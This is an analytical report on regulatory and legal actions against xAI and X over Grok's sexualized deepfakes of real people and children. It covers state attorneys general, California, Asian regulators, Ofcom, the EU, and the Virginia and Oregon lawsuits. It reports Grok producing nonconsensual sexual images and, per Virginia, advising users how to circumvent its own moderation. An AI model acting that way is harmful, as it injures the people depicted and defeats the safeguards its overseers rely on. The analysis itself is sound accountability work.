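The officials relied on news reports when they announced the letter and did not mention testing Grok themselves. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) says only that xAI "has indicated" that it introduced the measures. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how well the new filters worked, though it is good evidence of what the states wanted in January.

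They asked xAI to explain how it would:

- make Grok incapable of producing NCII or CSAM
- remove the images that Grok had already produced
- take action against the users who had created them
- let X users control whether Grok can edit their content

The attorneys general's first demand went far beyond X's 14 January promise that one account would stop making certain edits. They were concerned about NCII "wherever it is made or found", according to National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). That wording covers standalone Grok. They also told xAI that putting the tools behind a paywall was not enough.

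Taken literally, though, the demand may be impossible to meet while Grok can still draw nude adults. The attorneys general may have meant only that xAI should make failures very rare, but they don't seem to have specified an acceptable rate.

The second demand concerned harm already done. The attorneys general complained that X had failed to honor people's requests to take images down. They wrote that xAI, having let the tools "run rampant for a time", "must do more than disable their use".

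They also told the company to devote "sufficient attention and resources" to preventing harm. They had some reason to worry about resources, since Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents mentioned in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

The letter had no legal force. Kelley Drye noted that most of the states that signed it had not announced formal investigations and were using publicity to press for change. But the letter put xAI on notice that Virginia and Oregon doubted its safeguards, and ten months later those two states sued. The January coalition was bipartisan. Both attorneys general who sued are Democrats, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) pointed out. The other 33 signatories may also have been dissatisfied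 with xAI's response.

The announcements and law firm summaries don't include a reply from xAI, but they date from the days after the letter, and xAI may have answered privately. What the companies did later met some of the demands in part:

- **Editing controls.** By March, X had added a switch that stops people from tagging the Grok account to edit a photo. It left other ways of editing the photo open.
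- **Removal.** In May, xAI promised to remove reported images within 48 hours. The Take It Down Act was about to make removal on request a legal duty, so xAI might have done this without the letter.
- **Action against users.** In July, xAI sued a user whom it accused of generating CSAM.

The companies have not shown that they met the first demand, and Virginia says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results in November.

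### California's investigation

California did not sign the joint letter, presumably because it was already investigating xAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that investigation on 14 January, the day of X's statement. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that xAI immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes. He would have needed a court to enforce the demand, though The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) called it an order. Bonta said he appreciated xAI's recent steps, but they did not persuade him to drop the demand.

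Bonta told xAI to stop creating or sharing "digitized sexually explicit material" of minors or people who had not consented, and to stop helping anyone else do so, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A third demand covered any image of a person who is, or appears to be, under 18 engaging in or simulating sexual conduct.

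These demands differed in scope from X's January promise. Bonta's demand covered explicit images made through any version of Grok, but did not clearly cover a picture of an adult in a bikini. X's edit block covered bikinis, but only on the Grok account. xAI could have kept X's promise and still violated Bonta's demand if standalone Grok made a nude image of a real woman. The reverse was also possible if the Grok account put her in a bikini.

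Musk and X Safety had said that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Bonta's reference to helping others reflected his view that a company can break the law by facilitating what its users make. He cited California's criminal laws on child abuse imagery, a civil law on sexual deepfakes and the state's unfair competition law. But he described the material as "potentially illegal", and no court had ruled on his interpretation.

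Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing. On 17 February, more than four weeks after the letter, he told Reuters that his office was still investigating and was seeking confirmation from xAI, according to Media Selangor's *California builds AI oversight unit, presses xAI investigation* (2026). xAI may not have answered, or it may have answered and Bonta wanted more evidence. California does not appear to have sued over Grok or announced an outcome since then.

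### How Malaysia and Indonesia restored access

Several Asian governments had more immediate leverage because they could block Grok. Indonesia did so in January, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed, according to an article on LexisNexis.

Malaysia's communications regulator restricted access to Grok on 11 January and appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings. Officials met representatives of X on 21 January, and the regulator lifted the restriction on 23 January, saying that X "has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

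The Sun Malaysia noted that the regulator did not specify what the measures were. The regulator said it would continue to monitor X, but did not report testing the measures. Outsiders can therefore learn from its decision that X gave an assurance, but not whether the assurance was accurate.

Malaysia restored access on the day the 35 attorneys general told xAI its measures were not enough. Within the next week, CBS News and Reuters got Grok to make sexualized images of real people. Their reporters were in Britain and the United States, so Grok's restrictions may have been tighter in Malaysia.

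Indonesia imposed clearer conditions when its communications ministry began restoring access to Grok at the start of February. X Corp. had sent the minister a letter describing stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, and tighter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring online content, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". He said the ministry would keep checking the measures and could block Grok again.

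The published descriptions of the letter don't make clear how much X Corp. had already done. ANTARA described the letter as setting out "concrete plans", but VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* reported that the company said it had implemented several measures. These accounts could both be true if the letter listed some completed measures and promised others. The descriptions also don't identify the restricted features or say whether the limits applied to standalone Grok.

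India got a commitment from X without imposing a block. Its technology ministry judged X's first response inadequate and asked for details of what X had done about the images and how it would prevent more. On 11 January, government sources said that X had accepted its mistake and promised to comply with Indian law, according to LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). The article also reported that about 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked.

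If the sources were right, X was more contrite in private than in public, where it was warning users and had admitted no fault. But the admission comes secondhand from unnamed officials, who had an interest in showing that their pressure had worked. Blocking 3,500 items also doesn't show that Grok had stopped making new ones.

### Britain's investigation

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. It is examining whether X did enough to assess the risk of illegal images, prevent people from seeing them and remove them quickly. Ofcom called the 14 January changes a welcome development, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, but kept the investigation open.

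In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. The rules on illegal content generally do not cover an image that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, unless the chatbot found it by searching the internet or users can share it with each other on the service. Ofcom could therefore examine how Grok's images spread on X, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok.

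X had also left standalone Grok out of its January statement, so neither X's public promise nor the main British investigation covered the version that did worst in the press tests.

Ofcom said in the same update that it was considering a separate investigation of xAI, but only over whether children could reach pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, has a broader inquiry into both X and xAI, including whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

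Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime in Britain, but according to the update, creating or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February. CBS News ran its British test before that, on 26 January. X's geoblock was supposed to apply where the images are illegal, so X could argue that its promise did not yet cover images that users kept private there, although it had reportedly been blocking British users' requests since mid-January.

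According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, Ofcom announced an audit on 17 February in which its researchers would examine X and the version of Grok on X, using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control. The audit was due to run through March, but Ofcom does not appear to have published the results. They could be much better evidence than the press tests, because a regulator can repeat the same requests over several weeks and demand the company's internal records.

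In May, X made commitments to Ofcom about how it handles illegal hate and terrorism content. Ofcom confirmed that these were separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

Ofcom published the latest update on 14 October, in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed the problem immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the flaw was not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation.

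After that fix, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from seeing harmful material, and made no findings on that question. The case still covers sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent, because both are illegal.

Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by that date, which it must do before making a final one. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. If it decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

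### The European Union's investigation

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for very large online platforms, took note of X's additional measures in mid-January, according to a report on LexisNexis. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, and an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

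The investigation is largely about what X did before the scandal. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to identify and reduce serious risks from their services. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it is examining whether X did this for Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features. X could lose on the question of the report even if its January changes worked perfectly.

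Vergnolle's research suggests that X is vulnerable here. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", while acknowledging that people work hard to evade controls on it. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. The Commission has not adopted this interpretation in a decision, and X may have sent it a separate report on Grok that isn't public.

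The Commission wrote in its announcement that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. This was a tentative opening statement, and X can contest it.

dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reported that in July the Commission accepted changes X had proposed after an earlier fine for breaking EU rules. That agreement does not appear to concern Grok, so it is not evidence that the Commission approved Grok's safeguards.

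On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as undecided. The delay is hard to interpret because these cases are slow and the US government has been pressing Europe to scale back enforcement of the act. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, too late to apply to what Grok did in January.

### What the proceedings established

The firmest official findings about Grok's design come from Canada, where the Privacy Commissioner found that users could get around the January paywall with X's edit button. xAI also admitted there that it did not check whether users had permission to use a person's likeness.

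Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has publicly identified only one fault, which concerned age checks for pornography on X. It has not yet said whether X failed to protect people from Grok's images. The European Commission has not decided whether X assessed Grok's risks properly.

The American claims are still allegations. The attorneys general wrote that Grok's ability to make nonconsensual images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", inferring this from how xAI built and marketed Grok. Bonta's claim that xAI broke California law has not been tested in court either.

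X told the governments of Malaysia, Indonesia and India that it had acted or would act, but they published only summaries of its letters. Without the full letters, outsiders cannot check whether X promised those governments more than it promised its users.

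## Which safety statements do Virginia and Oregon call misleading?

Virginia and Oregon challenge X's January 2026 announcement about edits of real people, its claim of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's rules against exploiting children. Virginia also objects to more general assurances that the companies had working safeguards. Both states also make allegations that don't depend on any particular statement, namely that the companies didn't disclose risks they knew about and released Grok without standard protections.

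Virginia alleges that Grok could still make nonconsensual sexualized images when the state sued in November, and cites its own investigators' findings. Oregon cites tests and investigations that followed the January changes.

### How the two suits differ

Virginia sued in a state court in Richmond, and Oregon sued in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland. Each state sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under its own consumer protection law. The states coordinated their suits, and both hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, according to Stanciuc.

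Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue over Grok's images, but Baltimore had already sued. The city filed its case against xAI in March under its own consumer protection law, accusing the company of promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose tool, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual 'Deepfakes'* (2026).

Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features, failed to disclose known risks and engaged in "unconscionable" practices, Silverman reports. Virginia focuses on misrepresentation. It accuses the companies of falsely claiming to have adopted and enforced safeguards against consumers' "exposure" to harmful sexualized images, according to Rankin. It also criticizes Grok's design, but seems to do so mainly to show that the promised safeguards were missing.

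Virginia's reference to "exposure" means its case covers people who came across the images on X as well as those who appeared in them. Attorney General Jay Jones said he was seeking justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X". Account holders are clearly X's customers, but a woman in an altered photograph may never have used the platform.

*Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, lists three kinds of images: CSAM, nonconsensual intimate imagery, and "other non-consensual sexualized images". The last category is broad enough to include a photograph of a stranger edited to show her in a bikini. Without it, much of what X promised to stop in January might fall outside the case.

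Both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations, Rankin notes, and both cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualized images. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Jones and Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, also said Grok's images had victimized millions of people. The center's estimate doesn't support that figure because it counted images rather than victims.

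### The January assurances about edits

On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Virginia calls X's January statements about these changes "false, deceptive or misleading". Its main reason is that people could still make such images in the standalone app and on the Grok website. It also alleges that users openly shared ways around Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to respond.

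To show that the promise about the Grok account was false, Virginia would need examples of that account making the prohibited edits after 14 January. Such examples are scarce, since the New York Times found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis after that date. The many tests in which standalone Grok complied are better evidence that the announcement was misleading, because a reader could easily have thought X meant Grok as a whole, as some journalists did. The Verge's headline said X claimed to have "stopped Grok from undressing people", with no mention of a particular account.

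Oregon makes a milder allegation about the edits. It says X's measures did not fully resolve the problem, and cites later tests in which Grok still made sexualized images in some circumstances. That is very likely true, but X did not promise a complete fix. Oregon would have to show that consumers reasonably understood the announcement as promising one.

The same announcement said that X removed high-priority content, including CSAM and nonconsensual nudity. To dispute this, Oregon cites the finding that nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children in the center's study (about 30 of 101) were still on X at least a week later. Because the sample is small, the share of all such images that stayed up that long could plausibly be about 20 to 40 percent.

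Even 20 percent would be a bad result for a company that says it removes child abuse material. But some of the images may not legally have been CSAM, since the center counted images of children in swimwear. It is also unclear whether anyone had reported the posts to X. If someone had, X would have a much weaker excuse for leaving them up than if it hadn't found them.

The states also allege, in a claim that could be more damaging, that many of the images remained accessible through separate web addresses even after their removal, according to The Record. This can happen if a website deletes a post but leaves the picture file on its servers. X could then truthfully say it had taken down the post while anyone with the file's address could still open the picture.

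### The paywall

Virginia also criticizes xAI's decision in January to limit the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. The state alleges that the restriction did not stop people from making nonconsensual images and "simply made that generation profitable". Henry Ajder, the deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) at the time that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution".

Ajder was right that paying users could still make the images, but "simply" goes too far, because most of the images had come from users without paid accounts and the volume fell after the change. The claim about profit is also hard to prove. People could still use the image tools without subscribing, and many paying users had probably subscribed earlier for other reasons. A jump in new subscriptions from people who then made abusive images would be much better evidence.

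Virginia might have a stronger argument about the paywall announcement, which wrongly implied that free users had lost image generation and editing everywhere. But the allegation that news reports describe is about profit, not this wording.

### "Zero tolerance" and the rules on child exploitation

X says it has "zero tolerance" for any form of child sexual exploitation. Oregon argues that consumers who read this expected protections they did not get. The Record paraphrases the states as calling the assurance a lie because, they say, the companies deliberately released a product that flooded social media with abusive images. Dupré reports that Virginia alleges Musk's companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM".

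In its carefully worded sentence, Virginia alleges that the companies intended to release the product, which nobody disputes, but does not quite say they intended the CSAM. "Inundated" is also a strong word given the evidence. The center estimated that about 0.5 percent of the Grok account's images showed sexualized children, and not all of those would necessarily be CSAM. Still, even a few thousand such images would be terrible for a platform that advertises zero tolerance.

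The company can argue that "zero tolerance" means it punishes offenders, not that it can guarantee no one will offend. X did suspend some users, and SpaceX is suing at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation of Child Sexual* (2026). But two lawsuits are very few compared with the volume of suspected abuse. The argument also works better for material that users upload than for images made by the company's own chatbot, because it is hard to claim zero tolerance for images while supplying the tool that makes them.

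Oregon makes a similar argument about xAI's policies, which prohibited the sexual exploitation of children. Its complaint is that consumers who read this ban may assume xAI makes a serious effort to prevent such use. Oregon alleges that xAI did not, citing inadequate filters and testing.

xAI did repeat the rule in its published instructions for the Grok chatbot. Virginia points to the lines about good intent in the same instructions, which weakened the rule, but those instructions may not have governed the image tool.

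### Broader promises of safety

Jones also accused the companies of deceiving people more generally. In a statement quoted by Stanciuc, he said the companies had repeatedly assured consumers of protection from abuse, and that this "was false". The Virginia Attorney General's Office also quotes him saying that X gave users "false reassurances" that their data and images would be safe. In both statements Jones is summarizing what the companies told people, and Virginia will have a stronger case if it can point to particular promises with dates and exact wording.

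The Record reports, without quoting Musk, that he assured the public and regulators that Grok could no longer generate such images, and that the states dispute this. If he did say this without qualification, it would be easier to disprove than X's January announcement, because a single such image from any version of Grok would contradict it. In his best-known denial that month, he made the narrower claim that he was not aware of any *naked underage* images.

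Some of the advertising that Virginia cites could complicate its case. xAI promoted Grok as having a "rebellious streak" and being willing to answer "spicy questions". According to The Record, Virginia treats the "rebellious streak" slogan as a sign that executives knew people could use the tool to make CSAM and NCII. That inference is weak, since the slogan describes a chatbot's personality. The company could also reply that consumers who saw these advertisements had some warning that Grok had fewer limits than its competitors.

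The states can allege, without contradicting themselves, that xAI advertised Grok as permissive about sexual content and misled people about how well it protected real people. Someone who expects rude jokes or erotica about invented adults does not necessarily expect Grok to alter photos of their classmates to undress them.

### What the companies allegedly knew

Oregon alleges that the companies failed to disclose known risks, a claim that depends on what they knew and when. In August 2025, four months before the wave of images, consumer groups publicly described nearly the same danger. Consumer Federation of America noted that xAI had opened its video tool to free users on 7 August but did not offer the "spicy" option for uploaded photographs. It warned that xAI could remove that limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

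If the states are right that spicy mode worked on existing photographs of people, xAI must have removed the limit on using such photographs after the groups tested the tool on 11 August. That would be strong evidence that xAI accepted a known risk, although news reports of the lawsuits do not mention the groups' letter. X's safety teams also reportedly warned management, which would be more direct evidence of what the companies knew.

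SpaceX warned investors about the "heightened risks" of spicy mode in May 2026, months after the January images, so the warning can't show what executives knew in December. Companies also list many possible risks for investors, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But the warning does show that by May, SpaceX considered the risk serious enough to tell people buying its shares. Oregon could ask whether consumers got an equally clear warning.

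In October, SpaceX told investors in another filing that Virginia was considering legal action, Stanciuc reports. The company therefore had time to test and fix Grok before the state sued, though the filing did not admit that Virginia was right.

Oregon also uses SpaceX's filings to show how many people the images could reach. Nearly four fifths of the 550 million monthly users of Grok and X did not use Grok's AI features, but they could still see images that others made with Grok and posted on X.

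### The tip-line figures

To support its allegations about Grok's safeguards, Oregon cites a rise in reports to the CyberTipline, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's system for reporting suspected online child exploitation. According to Silverman, xAI and X Corp. together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88 percent. Oregon says the increase came after Grok Imagine launched on X.

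The increase in reports may reflect more abuse. The wave of sexualized images peaked in early January, and a company that receives more illegal requests or finds more illegal images should file more reports. Better detection could also explain the increase. X was under intense pressure that month, and xAI was adding filters that may have flagged material older ones missed. News coverage probably also led more users to report what they saw. If the company reports people whose requests it has blocked, a filter can increase the number of reports while the number of abusive images falls.

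Probably both happened. The timing strongly suggests that more abuse contributed to the increase, but the totals don't show how much came from Grok because they include reports from X Corp., whose users can upload abusive material unrelated to AI. As a rough comparison, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualized images of children. If each had led to one report in January, they would account for less than a quarter of the increase. But the estimate left out standalone Grok and most of January, and many of the images may not have led to reports.

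Two months are also too few to establish a trend. If monthly reports had often reached 200,000 in 2025, December would look unusually low and January fairly ordinary. A weekly count for each company that separated images Grok made from other material would be much more informative, and the companies should have most of the records needed to produce one.

Oregon's other figures cover only xAI. Citing data provided to Congress, Oregon says the company submitted more than 135,000 reports to the CyberTipline beginning in 2025, but fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. Together, xAI and X Corp. filed about 337,000 reports in December and January. If the 135,000 covers everything xAI filed through January 2026, at least 60 percent of those 337,000 must have come from X Corp., which runs the social network, and not from xAI, which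 develops Grok.

An unactionable report may describe a real crime but give police no way to find the person responsible. xAI might have had identifying information and failed to pass it on, or it might never have collected any. For example, it would have had little information about people who used Grok's website without an account. The word "initially" suggests that some reports may have become useful later, once investigators had more details.

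These figures matter most for the companies' promise to involve the police. X said in January that it reported accounts seeking child sexual exploitation material "as necessary", and in November it again cited its reports to law enforcement. If Oregon's numbers are right, more than nine in ten of xAI's reports were initially of little use to investigators. The numbers also make it hard for xAI to say it did not know people were trying to use its products this way.

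### The missing safeguards

Oregon's claim about "unconscionable" practices concerns how the companies built and released Grok. The state alleges that Grok lacked industry-standard filters, testing and monitoring. Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that people could not use them to produce sexualized images.

In Reuters' comparison, three rival chatbots refused every request, which supports part of this. But OpenAI's plans for an adult mode suggest that banning *all* sexual content was less widely accepted as a standard than refusing to sexualize real people. It is also harder for outsiders to compare how thoroughly companies test their models before release, since much of that testing is private.

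Virginia gives two accounts of the missing safeguards, saying in one passage that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and in another that the defendants "declined to implement" them. Removing a working filter would suggest a deliberate choice to accept more abuse, while never building one could also result from haste or a small safety team. The defendants could have removed some safeguards and never built others, and xAI's internal records should show which.

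Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in sexual content and used it to promote a lagging product. Spicy mode is good evidence that xAI wanted to attract users with sexual content, but weaker evidence that it wanted them to undress real people, a use that led to investigations of the company and temporary bans in several countries.

Rayfield said that xAI had lied about "non-existent safety measures", a stronger claim than the one in Oregon's complaint, which alleges that the filters were inadequate. Virginia refers to Grok's "limited" moderation. The descriptions by Virginia and in Oregon's complaint fit the evidence better, because Grok did refuse some requests.

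### Whether Grok could still make the images in November

Claims Journal reports that Virginia's investigators found Grok's image moderation inconsistent and found that the chatbot would advise users on how to get around it. The state makes the allegation in the present tense, saying that Grok "even advises users how to circumvent its own limited moderation measures", according to The Record.

A chatbot often has little information about the filters around it, so its advice on evading them might not work. Giving that advice is still a failure, and a fairly easy one to test for. It would also weaken the company's claim that abusers have to work "aggressively" to get past its safeguards.

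According to The Record, both lawsuits claim that Grok "remains capable" of making these images. Silverman's more detailed account of Oregon's complaint mentions only tests and investigations after the January announcement, and doesn't say that Oregon ran its own in November. Virginia's allegation about November is therefore clearer than Oregon's.

The present-tense allegation, as The Record describes it, covers NCII and other nonconsensual sexualized images but does not mention CSAM. The states' evidence about sexualized images of children comes mainly from the winter, so their claims about those images should not be read as claims about what Grok could still produce in November.

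## What must the states prove, and how does the company answer?

Virginia and Oregon must prove that Musk's companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. To collect penalties, they must also show that the companies acted willfully, though in Oregon it is enough to show that a company should have known it was breaking the law. Neither state has to prove that anyone lost money.

SpaceXSI has so far answered that abusers deliberately broke its rules and that it promptly tightened Grok's protections. It has not publicly responded to the claim that its safety statements were misleading. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have filed a defense in either court.

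### What counts as misleading

The Virginia Consumer Protection Act bars businesses from misrepresenting the characteristics, benefits or quality of what they offer consumers. It also bans "any other deception, fraud, false pretense, false promise, or misrepresentation" in a consumer transaction. Virginia relied on the same provisions when it sued Meta, according to the complaint reproduced in HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations*.

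Popular AI reports that Virginia also alleges the companies intentionally concealed risks. The state must show that its claims are more likely true than not. Virginia's Supreme Court held in *Ballagh v. Fauber Enterprises* (2015) that the act does not require the stricter standard of proof that applies to fraud.

Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act similarly bans claiming qualities that a product doesn't have. In *State ex rel. Rosenblum v. Living Essentials* (2023), a case about the 5-hour Energy drink, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the state did not have to prove that such a claim mattered to buyers' decisions. That ruling weakens what might otherwise be a good argument for SpaceXSI, that few people choose a chatbot because of its policy on child exploitation.

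A literally true statement can break either law if it leaves out something that changes its meaning. A used-car dealer who truthfully says he replaced the front brakes can still mislead a buyer if he knows the rear brakes don't work and doesn't say so. Oregon's act covers this directly because it counts failing to disclose a fact as a representation. Virginia's courts have long treated deliberate concealment as a form of fraud, and the state's ban on "any other deception" should cover half-truths too. X's 14 January announcement is the obvious candidate for a half-truth, because it was mostly accurate about the Grok account but did not mention the standalone app.

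Oregon also requires sellers to disclose any "known material defect" when they deliver a product. In *State ex rel. Rosenblum v. Johnson & Johnson* (2015), the state's Court of Appeals allowed a suit alleging that a painkiller's makers knew it might be defective and didn't tell buyers. Oregon could make a similar argument about Grok if it can show that the companies knew before launch how easily people could misuse the editor. SpaceXSI might reply that an editor that follows instructions is working as designed, but that defense would be awkward because it could imply that the company designed the editor to fulfill requests for sexual deepfakes.

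### Willfulness, harm and free accounts

Under Oregon's act, a violation is willful if the business "knew or should have known" that its conduct was a violation, so carelessness can be enough. Virginia's act doesn't define the word, but if the attorney general notifies a company by certified mail that a practice is illegal and the company continues, that is initial evidence of willfulness, which the company can try to rebut.

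SpaceX told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action. The state had probably contacted the company by then, since the act generally requires the attorney general to give a business notice and a chance to respond before suing. If the notice went by certified mail and the companies kept making the same assurances, Virginia could prove willfulness much more easily from that date on. The notice wouldn't help prove willfulness in January, for which Virginia would need something like internal messages or test results.

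xAI told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that it extended its filter to standalone Grok on 14 January, which could help either side. X's announcement looks less like willful deception if xAI's staff believed the filter worked, but leaving standalone Grok out of the announcement looks worse if they had already seen the filter fail.

Ordinary customers who sue must prove more than the states do. In *Owens v. DRS Automotive Fantomworks* (2014), Virginia's Supreme Court required a customer of a car-restoration shop to prove that he relied on a misrepresentation and suffered a loss. SpaceXSI may argue that the state should have to prove reliance too. That argument is weak against an injunction, because the act expressly exempts the attorney general from proving damages, but stronger against restitution, which returns money a company acquired from people through the violation.

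The companies could also argue that a free account isn't a consumer transaction. But Virginia's act covers advertising, licensing or selling a service for personal use, and Oregon's covers distributing a service "by sale, rental or otherwise". TikTok is also free, and in October 2025 a court in Richmond let all of Virginia's consumer protection claims against it proceed, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*).

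Any women in the altered pictures who never used X weren't its customers. That may not matter for penalties, which depend on what the companies told users. But it means some of the people Grok's images hurt most may get no money from these lawsuits.

### What the states could win

Virginia's maximum penalty is $2,500 for each willful violation, and Oregon's is $25,000. A judge can set a lower amount. In Virginia, the money goes to a state fund for public schools and not to victims.

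The total depends far more on how each court counts violations than on either maximum. Popular AI reports that Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. Virginia plans to prove its number at trial. Courts elsewhere have sometimes counted people instead. California's Supreme Court did so in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, where it counted the customers who heard the misrepresentations rather than the false claims. That ruling interpreted a California law, so it doesn't bind either court.

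Suppose a court in each state finds that the companies willfully made five misleading statements, and that the same 100,000 users in that state read all five. These numbers are invented.

| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum in Virginia | Maximum in Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each statement once | 5 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| Each user once | 100,000 | $250 million | $2.5 billion |
| Each statement to each user | 500,000 | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion |

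Counting each statement as one violation would produce a penalty that SpaceX would hardly notice. If a judge instead counted every statement to every user, the maximum penalty could violate the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines, so the judge would probably set a far lower one. Oregon's complaint seeks more than $1 million overall, according to Silverman. That figure includes other money besides penalties, which alone would take more than 40 violations at the maximum rate to reach it.

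Both states want the companies to give up any gains from violations, and Virginia also wants restitution for consumers. Oregon has demanded a jury trial and wants its legal fees paid. Both states also want court orders against further violations, which could matter more than the money.

But a company can obey an order against misleading statements just by promising less. SpaceXSI could make its statements accurate by warning users that Grok sometimes makes sexualized images of real people, without making the product any safer. Oregon's claim about "unconscionable" tactics is more ambitious because it challenges the decision to release Grok without adequate safeguards. It is also riskier, because the examples in Oregon's act mostly involve a seller exploiting a customer, such as someone who can't understand the agreement. The list isn't exhaustive, but a court would have to interpret it very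 broadly to cover a product whose main victims were often not the customers.

### The company's statement of 23 November

SpaceXSI responded on the day the states sued by emailing reporters a statement, which X's safety team also posted. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) noted that the statement did not directly address the lawsuits.

The company wrote that protecting children is "non-negotiable". It condemned sexual content involving minors, whether real or AI-generated, and said that neither this content nor nonconsensual explicit images of real people had a place on X or Grok. It said that people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine had deliberately violated its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

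When some of them succeeded earlier in the year, SpaceXSI said, it acted promptly to tighten its protections, which it continues to test and adjust. It said classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterward. It also said it takes action against offenders' accounts, notifies law enforcement and wants offenders prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law". *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (So, 2026) reports that the company has taken users to federal court at least three times.

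Blaming users is a poor defense to the charge of misleading consumers. A company that advertises a burglar-proof lock can't defend the advertisement by pointing out that burglars broke the law. Blaming users is a better defense to the charge of willfulness, because a company is less culpable if determined attackers got past its serious safeguards than if it barely tried to stop them. But the evidence doesn't support this defense well for the first wave of images, because Bouchaud found that people were asking for them in plain words.

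The attorneys general answered this defense in a CBS News interview, which *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (Bearing Drift, 2026) summarizes. Rayfield argued that companies that fall behind in AI make calculated business decisions about safety, and that the tool's sexual features drew subscribers and revenue. Jones emphasized how easy the tool was to use. If it really was easy to sexualize a child's photo with it, few abusers would have needed to work "aggressively" to do so.

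The appeal to the terms of service also has a problem with notice. In August, a California federal judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That case was about privacy, and abusers don't need to read the terms to know that undressing a stranger is wrong. But the states can cite the ruling if SpaceXSI argues that its terms warned ordinary consumers about Grok's limits.

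SpaceXSI's November statement also used a narrower term than X's January promise. It described protections against "explicit" images, whereas X had promised to stop edits of real people in revealing clothing. But the November statement covered Grok Imagine generally, while X's promise covered only the Grok account.

The change of wording means that the company's main public defense doesn't address much of what X promised in January. It doesn't show that the company dropped its block on bikini edits. The company's August policy bans undressing real people, and it was responding to lawsuits whose most serious allegations concern children and explicit images. The states' lawyers could ask witnesses under oath whether the Grok account's block on revealing clothing was still running on 23 November.

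### Arguments the companies have made in other cases

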